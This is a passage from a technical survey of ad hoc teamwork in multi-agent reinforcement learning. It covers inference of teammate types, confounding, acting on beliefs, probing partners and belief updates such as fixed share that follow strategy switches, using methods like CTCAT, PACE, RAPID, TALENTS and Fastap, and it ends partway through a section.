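In a further experiment, the agent could see only its own cell and what it was carrying. Its partners ranged from competent to almost random. Agents trained with this whole range delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The agents could see neither the partner nor its actions, so they could learn about it only from how it left their shared work. The experiment did not measure what the agents inferred about their partners, so part of the gain may come from habits that suit any unreliable partner.

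### The right type with the wrong response

A correct belief about a teammate's type is useful only if the response stored for that type is right. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) show in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* that training can produce the wrong response even when the agent infers the type perfectly. Teammates of the same type still differ, and exploration rules or stored data can lead the agent to try one policy mostly with easy teammates and another mostly with difficult ones. The policy tried with easy teammates then looks better than it is. In causal terms, the individual teammate is a confounder because it influences both the choice of policy and the result.

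A medical study of two treatments for kidney stones illustrates the problem. The patients correspond to teammates of one type, and the treatments to the agent's policies.

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had the better record for both kinds of stone but the worse record overall, because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. A learner given only the diagnosis, and not the stone size, will tend to recommend closed surgery, which is the worse choice for both kinds of stone. Four of the five standard learning algorithms that Xing and colleagues tried clearly favored closed surgery, and the fifth rated the two almost equally.

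Their correction, CTCAT, changes how much each piece of experience counts. When the agent used policy $\pi$ with individual $n$ of type $\theta$, the result gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p(\pi \mid \theta)}{p(\pi \mid \theta, n)}$$

Each case's weight is how often the agent used the policy with the type as a whole, divided by how often it used the policy with that individual. Half of all patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did, so each of those open surgeries counts 2.05 times. Among patients with large stones, 77% had open surgery, so each counts 0.65 times. The weighted success rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed, which correctly ranks open surgery higher. CTCAT's estimates were 84% and 79%.

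To measure the effect on ad hoc agents, Xing and colleagues built a hunting game with four prey and four candidate policies, one of which was best with every teammate of the type. They trained agents on uneven mixes of teammates, each chosen to make one of the inferior policies look good. LIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS shifted towards the policy the mix favoured, as did a version of LIAM that could see everything its teammate saw, but CTCAT's choice stayed the same.

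Observing the teammate for longer helped only a little. With 15 steps of observation instead of 5 before choosing, most of the other methods picked the best policy about 10 percentage points more often, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT. The experiment did not vary the amount of training, but the argument about causes implies that more training would not help either. As long as the mix behind each policy stays uneven, more data only makes the agent surer of a biased average.

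CTCAT requires the designer to know which individual produced each piece of training data, and it assumes that the individual is the only source of bias in the comparison. It also cannot make up for missing experience, because if the agent never tried a policy with some teammate, there is no result to reweight.

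## Choosing actions before the strategy is known

An ad hoc agent has to act from the first step, when its belief about its teammate's strategy may be little better than a guess. Three common rules turn a belief into an action, and they can produce different actions from the same belief.

### Three rules for acting on a belief

Playing the best response to the most likely type takes the least computation. Barrett and colleagues use this rule in PLASTIC-Policy, the robot soccer version of their framework, which already stores a response to each past team.

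PLASTIC-Model, the version for the predator-prey game, plans by simulating many possible futures. For each one, it samples a teammate model with probabilities given by its belief. The model stays fixed throughout the simulation, because changing models midway could lead to states that none of them predicts. The agent then picks the action with the best average result across the simulations. On a 5×5 grid with known greedy teammates, an agent planning this way made 91.7 captures, compared with 92.8 for an exact method. The exact method needed 12 hours of computation, while the simulations took less than ten seconds per episode.

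HBA, the algorithm of Albrecht and colleagues, maximises the expected payoff over all types. With one teammate, the value of the agent's own action $x$ after history $H$ is

$$E(x \mid H) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta \mid H) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid H, \theta)\, Q(H, x, a)$$

$$Q(H, x, a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, x, a)\,\Bigl[u(s, x, a) + \gamma \max_{x'} E(x' \mid H')\Bigr]$$

Here $u$ is the payoff, $\gamma$ is the discount on future payoffs, and $H'$ is the history extended by both actions and the new state $s'$. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so designers use sampling instead in large tasks, much as PLASTIC-Model does.

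The rules give different results in a small example that uses the payoff table from the first section. The agent is 60% sure that its teammate always plays b0 and 40% sure that the teammate always plays b1.

| Ad hoc agent's action | Teammate always plays b0 (60%) | Teammate always plays b1 (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 25 | 1 | 15.4 |
| a1 | 10 | 30 | 18.0 |
| a2 | 0 | 33 | 13.2 |

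The best response to the most likely type is a0, but a1 earns 2.6 more on average. Since a1 is not the best response to either type, an agent that only chooses among stored best responses can never play it. Mixing the stored responses in proportion to the belief, as RecBayes does, would earn even less, 14.5. Simulation would find a1, because each action's average over the sampled types approaches its value in the last column.

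The two rules agree once the belief in b0 passes 66%, because a0 is then the best choice under both. In the running example they always agree, because there are only two types and either mistake is equally bad.

### Filling the gap in a shared kitchen

Acting on the most likely hypothesis is also less risky when the agent can revise its choice at the next step. *Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) relies on this in a kitchen game where agents chop vegetables, plate them and deliver the dish without communicating. Its method, Bayesian delegation, treats each possible allocation of agents to subtasks as a hypothesis. Two agents and two subtasks give four allocations, because the agents can split the subtasks in two ways or work together on either one.

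1. The agent gives a prior of zero to any allocation with a subtask that nobody can start yet, and a higher prior to allocations that the team could finish quickly.
2. After each step it multiplies the belief in each allocation by the probability of everyone's moves under it. Moves that bring an agent closer to completing its subtask are more probable.
3. It picks the most likely allocation and does its own part. If the others have different subtasks, it plans a route around them. If it shares a subtask, it plans for both agents as a single controller would and carries out its own moves.
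4. It resets the prior whenever a subtask becomes possible or someone completes one.

If a teammate walks toward the tomato, the agent comes to believe that the lettuce is left for it. It can learn this quickly because the method assumes that teammates rarely waste steps. With the published settings and an open floor, a step toward the tomato and away from the lettuce is about 17 times as probable for a teammate fetching the tomato as for one fetching the lettuce. In the running example, the ratio is 2.3.

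Over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of Bayesian delegation agents finished in 35.3 steps on average. Pairs that started with the same prior but never updated it took 37.6 steps, and pairs that updated from a uniform prior took 50.4. Updating made a larger difference with three agents, who took 34.5 steps when they updated and 41.3 when they did not.

Bayesian delegation's advantage shrank with unfamiliar partners. When paired with the other kinds of agent in the study, it took 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for the uniform-prior version and 50.0 for the version without updating, with standard errors of about 0.8. Agents that ignored their partners' subtasks or could not share one took more than 62 steps. The ability to plan joint work therefore seems to have helped ad hoc teams much more than inference did. All the partners worked from the same list of subtasks, which real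 strangers might not do.

### The value of waiting

Some choices, such as capturing a prey in the hunting game, are permanent, so the agent has to decide how long to watch before making them. In the running example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right prey and 0 for choosing the wrong one, and loses 0.02 for each observation.

After one observation the agent is right 70% of the time. A second observation alone cannot improve its choice, because if the two moves agree the agent keeps its first guess, and if they disagree the odds return to 50/50 and switching would not help. Two more observations raise the accuracy to 78.4%, which adds 0.084 to the expected payoff, while the observations themselves subtract 0.04. The third observation matters only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. An agent that makes it only then is just as accurate and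 loses 0.028 on average instead of 0.04.

A one-step lookahead rule stops after the first observation because the gain from another is zero and the penalty is 0.02. The best plan is to keep watching until one direction leads by three moves.

| Lead at which the agent commits | Accuracy | Average number of observations | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no observation) | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
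| 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.78 |

Waiting for a 95% belief, which requires a lead of four, is slightly too cautious here. The right threshold depends on how much each observation reduces the payoff. If the reduction were 0.1, the agent should commit after the first observation, and if it were 0.005, the agent should wait for a lead of five. Wallace and colleagues found the same trade-off in Coordination Ring, where scores fell once their agent watched for more than 20 steps.

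HBA can calculate the value of waiting by itself. Its formula evaluates $E(x' \mid H')$ using the belief the agent would hold after seeing the imagined events, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent would learn from it. Albrecht and colleagues therefore call exploration implicit in HBA. But this works only if the true type is in the candidate set and the agent plans far enough ahead. A plan that stops after one observation has the same flaw as the one-step rule, and in such cases they suggest adding deliberate exploration.

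### Actions that make types reveal themselves

In the running example the agent can only watch, but in other tasks its own actions determine how much it learns. *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) proposed weighing the reward an agent could lose by exploring against the value of information, meaning how much better the agent could act if it knew more.

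A probe cannot be worth more than perfect information. In the 60/40 example above, an agent that knew its teammate's type would earn 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 33 = 28.2 on average, 10.2 more than it earns with a1. A probe is therefore worth at most 10.2 per remaining step. The actual gain can be well below the limit. After one observation in the running example, perfect information would be worth 0.30, but the best plan for further watching gains only 0.12 after costs.

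The learning teammate from the first section looks like a fixed b0 player for as long as the agent plays a0. The agent can find out which it faces by playing a1 once and then returning to a0. If the teammate is fixed, this probe lowers the total reward by 15. If it is a learner, it answers with b1, and the agent can then lead it to b2, which yields 40 a step instead of 25. After subtracting the reward lost along the way, discovering a learner raises the total by 44 over ten steps and 644 over fifty. The probe therefore raises expected reward if the agent's belief in a learner is above 25% with ten steps left, or above 2.3% with fifty.

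Larger games are too complex for such calculations, but an agent can learn to probe. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, trained an agent called PACE with a bonus for revealing its partner's identity. During training, a network called the identifier looks at the agent's observations and actions and estimates which member of the training pool it has met. The agent's reward is

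$$r + c\,h$$

where $r$ is the payoff of the task, $h$ is the probability that the identifier gives to the true partner, and $c$ shrinks to zero over the course of training. The bonus makes it worthwhile to visit situations that expose the partner's strategy even if they earn nothing at the time.

PACE was tested in simplified poker, a cooking game, and a pursuit game with both a teammate and opponents. In the cooking game, each partner handles only the ingredients of its favourite recipe, and a wall hides half the kitchen until the agent walks over.

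| Game | Correct response known | PACE | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker (reward) | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| Cooking (success rate) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Pursuit (reward) | −2.82 | −3.93 | −4.34 |

In the cooking game, removing the bonus but keeping the identifier lowered the success rate from 0.55 to 0.17, because the agent stopped visiting the hidden half. This is strong evidence that the gain came from probing and not only a better model of the partner. With ten human participants, the success rate was 0.50, compared with 0.07 for a version of LIAM that remembers earlier episodes.

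The time available changed how PACE played, as in the calculation above. Poker agents trained for 20-game meetings did best over the first 20 games, with an average reward of 0.029. Over 150 games they earned 0.046, while agents trained for 150-game meetings earned 0.053. Training also has to cover the kinds of partner the agent will meet. When the training pool favoured two of the nine recipes, the cooking success rate fell to 0.19.

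PACE's bonus rewards the agent even for telling apart partners that call for the same response. The cooking pool had 18 partners and nine recipes, so some partners had the same target dish and differed only in details such as their route. Reducing the bonus to zero during training limits this weakness.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gets agents to probe by changing their training partners, without adding a bonus. Some partners follow one fixed convention, and others can adapt to several conventions but not all. An agent trained with both kinds has a reason to try for a better convention before settling for the partner's current one. In a 20-round matching game, the agent kept trying for a better convention for three to six rounds when its partner was fixed on the worst one, while agents trained with most other methods gave in within three.

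Probing raised scores with adaptive partners and lowered them slightly with fixed ones. When every convention had a different value, the agent scored 53 with adaptive partners in the matching game, compared with 48 for the best alternative. In a simulated manufacturing task, it scored 54 and the best alternative scored 14, because other agents often waited endlessly for their partner to commit first. Sriraman and colleagues reported a loss of 0 to 5% with fixed partners, but the loss was larger in one version of the manufacturing task, where the agent scored 74 and the best alternative 81. They did not compare the agent with PACE.

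A probe is safest when the agent can undo it. *NestRL* (2026) describes a cooking agent that picks up an ingredient, watches the partner's reaction and delays plating, which is irreversible, until the partner has shown what it can cook. The paper reports that partners reacted after a median of 12 steps when they could use the ingredient and 29 when they could not, so even a slow reaction was informative. In 95% of episodes, the agent plated an ingredient the partner could use. However, its first pick-up was already suitable in 87% of episodes, so the evidence that it can recover from a bad first choice comes from relatively few cases.

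### Mistaking noise for a change of intent

A partner's random moves can also mislead an agent that has already found the right response. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that learning agents lose cooperation because they read a partner's exploration as a change of intent. Their main example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose Stag or Hare. Stag pays $r_c$ to a player whose partner also chooses it and $r_s$ to a player who chooses it alone. Hare always pays $r_h$, which lies between the two. If the partner plays Stag with probability $q$, Stag is the better choice only when

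$$q \ge p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s}$$

With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the threshold $p^*$ is 0.7.

An agent with a belief over types can make this mistake too. Suppose a reliable partner plays Stag 90% of the time and an unreliable one 20%, and the agent is 95% sure that its partner is reliable. If the partner plays Hare once, that belief falls to 70% and the expected probability of Stag falls to 0.693. The agent then switches to Hare, even though a reliable partner also plays Hare 10% of the time. If the partner plays Stag next, the agent's belief recovers to 91% and it switches back. But if the partner reasons the same way, the agent's switch may lead the partner to play Hare too, and each will then become more convinced that the other is unreliable.

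The agents that Ganguly and colleagues analyse have no types. They adjust their probability of playing Stag directly from the payoffs. The analysis assumes a repeated game with no changing state, in which each agent sees both actions but only its own payoff, and the partner's policy stays within a fixed distance of a typical one. For an agent that starts slightly above the threshold, by $\epsilon$, and whose partner explores at rate $\delta$, they derive

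$$p(t) \approx p^* + \epsilon\, e^{-\lambda \delta t}, \qquad \lambda = \eta\,\frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s}$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of playing Stag and $\eta$ is its learning rate. They conclude that an agent that falls below $p^*$ ends up playing Hare for good.

This does not follow from the formula, because $p(t)$ approaches the threshold but never crosses it. A collapse would also need an unlucky run of Hares, and it would not be permanent against every partner. The average direction of learning depends on how often the partner plays Stag, not on how often the agent does, so an agent whose partner keeps playing Stag more often than the threshold will drift back to Stag. The argument is most convincing when both agents are learning and both move toward Hare.

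Making the agent averse to risk does not help, since Stag is the risky option and a penalty on variable payoffs raises the threshold. Their algorithm, RATTL, weakens the agent's response to uncertain evidence instead. It multiplies each update that follows a Stag by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is a running average of how often the partner has played Stag and $\beta$ sets the strength of the damping. At $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 0.83.

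They state that RATTL lowers the threshold by $\beta p^*(1-p^*)/(r_c - r_s)$. That would take it from 0.70 to 0.68 in this game, but their table of predictions gives 0.58. Their starting condition also implies that the reduction should be multiplied by $b - r_h$, where $b$ is the agent's recent average payoff. The damping therefore makes an agent more willing to cooperate if it has been earning more than Hare pays, and less willing if it has been earning less.

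In the main experiment, RATTL with $\beta = 1$ learned to cooperate steadily, ordinary PPO played Stag about 63% of the time, and RATTL with $\beta = -1$, which amplifies the updates, settled on Hare. The partner drew a new random mixture of Stag and Hare at every step and never learned, so the experiment could not show two learners driving each other away from cooperation. Because this partner plays Stag about half the time, the best response in a game with a threshold of 0.7 would be Hare, and a high rate of Stag is not necessarily a success.

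In a further test with up to 40% partner noise, the ordinary risk-neutral learner still played Stag more than 90% of the time, which counts against the predicted collapse. Agents with $\beta$ of 1 and 2 fell to about 50%. Ganguly and colleagues call these agents risk-averse, but they call $\beta = 1$ risk-seeking in the main experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the two tests used the same method.

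## Keeping the belief able to follow a change of strategy

The updates described so far weigh a move from the start of the task as heavily as the latest one, so they respond slowly when the teammate changes type. Suppose the teammate in the running example plays North for 50 steps. It makes about 35 moves north and 15 south, a net lead of 20, and the agent's odds for type North reach about 23 million to 1. If the teammate then switches to South, the lead shrinks by 0.4 per step on average, so the belief takes about 50 steps to return to even and about 60 to reach 95% for type South. Until the odds are even, the agent keeps heading for the wrong prey.

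The lag grows with the time the two have spent together. If the teammate switches after 10 steps as North, the belief would return to even in about 10 steps, and after 500 steps it would need about 500. A gentler update does not shorten the lag. PLASTIC's polynomial weights shrink the effect of every move, including those that built up the lead, so the belief still takes 50 steps to return to even. It then needs another 27.5 steps to reach 95%, compared with 10 under Bayes' rule.

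### Sliding windows and discounting

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, where the agent computes its belief from only the prior and the last $w$ moves. After a switch, moves of the new type replace the old ones, so the expected lead returns to zero after $w/2$ steps, however long the teammate played its old type. The table shows the effect of three window lengths in the running example. Its last two columns are for a teammate that never switches.

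| Window | Steps to return to even | Steps to reach 95% | Share of steps favouring the wrong type | Share of steps with at least 95% belief in the true type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 5 | 10 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 20 moves | 10 | 15 | 1.7% | 89% |
| 40 moves | 20 | 25 | 0.2% | 99% |

A shorter window lets an agent react sooner to a change of strategy but makes it more likely to misread a run of chance moves. Goel and colleagues' agent resets its belief when its partner finishes a skill, and also caps the window at a fixed number of steps. The reset suits a kitchen, where a partner is likely to change jobs when it has just finished one.

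Discounting fades old evidence gradually instead of dropping it all at once. At each update the agent raises its old beliefs to a power $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto \pi(a_t \mid H_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, a move loses half its weight after about 14 steps. The agent stores only one number per type, not a list of recent moves. In the running example, the average lead levels off at 8 moves, the same as with a 20-move window. The belief is steadier than with the window, favouring the wrong type at about 0.5% of steps, but it takes 13 steps to return to even odds after the switch and 26 to reach 95%.

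Both methods discard old evidence at a fixed rate, whether or not new moves help the agent tell the types apart. If both types would move the same way for 20 steps, an agent with a 20-move window loses everything it had learned about the teammate.

### Fixed share

With fixed share, the agent keeps its evidence but never lets any type fall out of reach. After each ordinary update, which gives the belief $\tilde b$, it returns a small part $\alpha$ of the total to all $K$ types equally:

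$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde b_{t+1}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two types and $\alpha = 0.02$, no belief can fall below 0.01 or rise above 0.99, so the log-odds never exceed ln 99, or about 4.6. Each move of the new type lowers them by 0.339 on average, so the lag drops from 50 steps to at most about 14. The lag is usually shorter, because the sharing step also pulls an extreme belief toward the middle. Sharing lowers odds of 99 to 1 to about 50 to 1, but barely changes odds of 2.33 to 1. The next table assumes the teammate switches after 50 steps as North and every move has its average effect.

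| Update | Steps to return to even | Steps to reach 95% for South |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50 | 60 |
| Polynomial weights, $\eta$ = 0.5 | 50 | 78 |
| Window of 20 moves | 10 | 15 |
| Discounting, $\lambda$ = 0.95 | 13 | 26 |
| Fixed share, $\alpha$ = 0.02 | 9 | 20 |

The drawback is that the agent can never become certain. However many moves north it sees in a row, its belief in type North never exceeds 98.3%, so an agent that waits for 99% before capturing a prey will never capture one. The belief is also less stable. Four moves south in a row lower it from its usual level of about 97% to just below 50%, and a North teammate's last four moves will all have been south at 0.8% of steps. Under plain Bayes after 50 steps, the same four moves would make no practical difference.

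### When fixed share is exact Bayesian inference

Fixed share is equivalent to Bayes' rule for one kind of teammate. After each step, this teammate keeps its type with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise draws a type at random from the list, possibly the same one again.

1. It observes an action and multiplies the belief in each type by that type's likelihood. The rescaled result, $\tilde b$, is the correct belief about the type that produced the action.
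2. It works out which type will produce the next action. A type can be in force because the teammate kept it, with probability $(1-\alpha)\,\tilde b(\theta)$, or because the teammate drew it, with probability $\alpha/K$. The sum is the fixed-share formula.

These two steps are the forward algorithm for a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and the visible signs depend on it. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out this equivalence, and also that a share of 0 gives plain Bayes while a share of 1 gives an agent that never learns. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) notes that the share can also be divided according to an unequal prior, and that the extra step takes constant time per type.

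Fixed share predates this interpretation and is more general. Herbster and Warmuth introduced it in 1998 to combine the predictions of several experts, multiplying each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$. This multiplier equals the likelihood only if the loss is logarithmic and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. Otherwise the agent still follows switches, but its weights are no longer the probabilities of the types.

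The share is also larger than the chance of a real switch, because some draws return the type the teammate already had. With two types, a share of 0.02 corresponds to one switch every 100 steps on average. If the teammate goes out of sight for 34 steps, the agent's belief in type North falls from 97% to 74%, which is correct if the teammate switches at that rate.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, treat fixed share as a prior over whole sequences of types, and this gives a guarantee that holds however the teammate behaves. The agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any given sequence by at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability of that sequence. In the running example, take the sequence of 50 steps as North followed by 50 as South. Its prior probability is 0.5 for the first type, 0.99 for each of the 98 times the teammate keeps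 its type, and 0.01 for the switch. Fixed share therefore loses at most

$$-\ln\left(0.5 \times 0.99^{98} \times 0.01\right) \approx 6.3$$

compared with a forecaster who knew both types and the moment of the switch. Plain Bayes loses about 17, because it goes on predicting with the wrong type for about 50 steps at 0.339 each.

Koolen and de Rooij name two drawbacks. The designer has to set the switching rate in advance, and a poor choice adds a loss that grows in proportion to the length of the task. The bound also grows with time even when the teammate hardly ever switches. With a share of 0.02, it grows by about 10 every 1,000 steps for a teammate that never switches. They describe versions that lower the rate over time, learn it from the data, or allow for clusters of switches. Another version makes jumps between similar experts more likely than jumps between distant ones, which would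 suit a teammate whose skill drifts.

### RAPID: keeping alternative goals alive

Sarratt and Jhala brought the idea to ad hoc teamwork. Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, observed that polynomial weights slow the belief down without limiting how far it can go, so a long run of evidence for one goal can still make a later change of goal very hard to see. RAPID gives each goal a loss of 0 if it predicted the teammate's action and 1 if it did not, multiplies the belief in each goal by $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and mixes the rescaled result with the uniform starting belief:

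$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \beta\, b_0(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\tilde b_{t+1}(\theta)$$

This is fixed share with a simpler loss. They set $\beta$ to 0.85 by trial, which is a very large share. With two possible goals, the belief in either one cannot rise above 54%, however much evidence supports it, and the latest informative action nearly always decides which goal has the higher belief.

The test used Cops and Robbers, a maze game in which two cops must be in a robber's cell at the same time to catch the robber. Some mazes have one-way doors that can trap a cop. The teammate moved toward its target, except that 10% of its moves were random. One version never changed target, another changed once on its eighth turn, and a third changed at random, more often when its target was relatively far away. The agent planned by simulating 100 games per turn, and each pairing of agent and teammate played 100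 games in each of five mazes.

RAPID needed significantly fewer observations than Bayes' rule to recognise a new target in six of ten cases. In the first maze, with the teammate that switched once, it needed 1.00 action on average, compared with 5.04 for Bayes' rule. RAPID also finished in significantly fewer steps in nine of fifteen cases and took significantly more steps in one. The table gives the average steps with the teammate that switched once, and includes results for an agent that always knew the current target.

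| Maze | Bayes' rule | RAPID | Current target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 32.0 | 27.9 | 18.7 |
| b | 37.7 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| c | 34.7 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| d | 63.6 | 49.3 | 76.0 |
| e | 44.8 | 35.6 | 20.2 |

In mazes b and d, the agent that knew the target did worse than the agent that used Bayes' rule. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that it committed early to a target the teammate was about to abandon. An agent can therefore follow a switch perfectly and still lose by acting as if the current type will last. Three of RAPID's nine gains came with the teammate that never changed target, so part of its advantage was probably quicker recovery from a wrong first guess. The same quickness makes RAPID sensitive to noise, and in four of the fifteen cases it had the right target significantly less often than Bayes' rule did.

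Later in 2015, the pair studied how to tune such updates when observations are noisy in *Tuning Belief Revision for Coordination with Inconsistent Teammates*. Sarratt, by then publishing as Santarra, summed up this work in *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates* (Santarra, 2016). The paper argues that exact inference needs either known switching probabilities or a way to learn them, and an ad hoc agent starts with neither. Any method that learns from actions also has to wait for the teammate to act, which is too late if the task allows only a few attempts. Santarra instead let the agent ask its teammate what it would do in a particular situation. In a maze, the most useful questions were often about the places where paths divide.

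Keeping a spread of hypotheses also helped in Tisnikar and colleagues' household task. When the partner's capabilities changed after five tasks, their method dropped its old estimates, and the share of capabilities it estimated wrongly fell back to about 0.1.

### TALENTS: fixed share over learned strategies

RAPID needs a list of goals. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, which instead learns teammate types from records of play, then uses fixed share to track which type the current teammate matches. The researchers built it for a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and bonuses for quick deliveries.

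1. A population of trained agents plays 500 to 700 games of 2,400 steps.
2. An encoder, trained with the variational objective, compresses 50 steps of an agent's play into eight numbers, from which a decoder predicts the agent's next 50 actions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups these compressed strategies. The number of clusters is the one that best separates them by a standard measure, the silhouette score.
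4. In each training game, the decoder plays the partner, using a strategy drawn from one cluster. The cooperator knows the cluster and learns a set of adjustments for it that make some actions more likely and others less.
5. During play, the decoder predicts the new partner's next action under each cluster. Fixed share updates the weights, and the cooperator responds to the cluster with the highest weight.

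The measure in step 3 gave 11 clusters for the open kitchen. Cooperators trained with 11 clusters scored 866, compared with 741 for 8 clusters, 725 for 14, and 651 for a single cluster, so dividing partners into types raised scores considerably.

TALENTS uses a logarithmic loss, but with a learning rate of 0.2 and a share of 0.4, so it is far from exact Bayesian filtering. In a hidden Markov model, a share of 0.4 over 11 clusters corresponds to a partner who changes strategy about every three steps. Each sharing step cuts the influence of earlier observations to 60% of what it was, so the leading cluster depends mostly on the partner's last five or so actions. In the running example, these settings would rank the wrong type first at about one step in five. Choices in a kitchen, such as which of two recipes to start, probably reveal more about a partner's strategy than single moves on a grid.

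### What the TALENTS experiments found

To test whether TALENTS could follow a switch, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game, at step 1,200, with one that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with a version that had the same weights and learning rate but never shared. That version failed to move its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half. This is good evidence that a belief needs some way to forget, but weak evidence for fixed share in particular, because they tried no window or discounting, and 1,200 steps of accumulated evidence is close to the worst case for a belief that never forgets.

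The broader comparison used 12 held-out partners with varied preferences. GAMMA also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types, and the plain best response trains directly with the population. The scores below come from the most varied of three training populations.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
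| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

With the other two populations, TALENTS led clearly in Ring as well. In Forced Coordination, where the two players have strictly separate jobs, the plain best response scored highest with all three populations. The researchers attribute this to TALENTS and GAMMA having trained with many ineffective partners, with whom a team scores almost nothing in that layout, leaving little reward to learn from. TALENTS made this worse by training more often with the hardest partners. Knowing a partner's type may also help less when the layout fixes each player's duties.

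In a preliminary comparison averaged over the kitchens, TALENTS scored 606, compared with 549 for E3T, which predicts its partner's intentions, and 313 for PACE. PACE adapts from one game to the next, and Ma and colleagues had shown it doing so when partners changed after five of ten games. It detected the change from its rewards, cleared its memory and succeeded in 44% of games, compared with 55% when partners stayed the same.

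The human study recruited 119 participants online. Each played four-minute games with TALENTS, GAMMA and the plain best response, in random order, in the open, hallway or forced-coordination kitchen. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed. TALENTS teams scored significantly higher than both other teams, and participants rated TALENTS higher than the plain best response for fluency and trust. The reported statistics imply that about 86 participants remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings after the researchers removed inactive players and careless answers. The study is a fair test of the whole system because people can change strategy whenever they like. But no participant played with the version that never shared, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from following changes.

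TALENTS can change its response at every step because it updates only the adjustments to its action probabilities. Changing plans that often takes a lot of computation for an agent that plans with a language model. Goel and colleagues found that simple replanning rules could match their own agent's reward only by replanning more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as their agent did.

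### What the regret bound promises

The case for fixed share in TALENTS rests partly on a bound on tracking regret, the difference between the agent's total loss and that of the best sequence of clusters with $m$ segments. For $N$ clusters and $T$ steps it is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{T\left(m \ln N + m \ln \tfrac{T}{m}\right)}\right)$$

For one swap in a game of 2,400 steps with 11 clusters, the expression is 213, or about 0.09 per step, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Because the expression grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss approaches that of someone who knew when to change clusters. The result needs no assumption about why or when the partner switches.

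The bound doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, with a truly novel partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. It limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, but a small prediction error can still lose many points if two similar strategies need different responses. It also takes the partner's actions as given, although a better response early on might have led the partner to act differently. TALENTS also doesn't meet two of the bound's conditions. The bound assumes the best possible share, which for one swap in 2,400 steps would be about 0.0004, a thousand times smaller than the 0.4 that TALENTS uses. And it covers an agent that mixes the clusters by weight, whereas TALENTS always follows the leading cluster. The evidence for TALENTS therefore comes from its test scores.

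### Fastap: training for quick recognition

*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to follow a switch. The method, Fastap, controls several agents, and the teammates it does not control may change at any moment in an episode. It begins by generating groups of teammates and clustering them with the Chinese restaurant process, which does not fix the number of clusters beforehand. The prior probability that a new group joins an existing cluster is proportional to the number of groups already there, and a small constant sets the prior probability that it starts a new one. In the foraging task, the ninth group would have a 6% prior chance of starting its own cluster. Fastap multiplies each cluster's prior by a measure of how well the cluster's average strategy predicts the group's actions, then assigns the group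 to the cluster with the highest product.

An encoder then learns to turn the history of an episode into a context vector $z_t$ for the current teammates. Its training minimises

$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^m_t - \bar z^m \rVert^2 \;-\; \ln\det R$$

where $\bar z^m$ is the average vector for cluster $m$. The first term pulls the vector to its cluster's average as early in the episode as possible and holds it there. The matrix $R$ records how close the cluster averages are to one another, and its determinant shrinks to zero if two of them coincide, so the second term keeps them apart. This encoder sees everything, and each agent trains a local one to match it from its own observations, much as in ODITS.

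Fastap is meant to handle sudden changes of teammate, but Zhang and colleagues do not appear to train it on them. Their published procedure keeps teammates fixed within each training episode and changes them only in testing, although elsewhere they refer to a training distribution of changes. The network learns to recognise teammates quickly from the start of an episode, and this ability has to carry over to recognising new ones partway through.

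The main test was a foraging game on a 6×6 grid, where agents see only the cells next to them and each episode lasts 25 steps. The table gives the average return, where 1 means the team collected all the food. Fastap's encoder loss comes from ESCP, a method for sudden changes in a single agent's environment.

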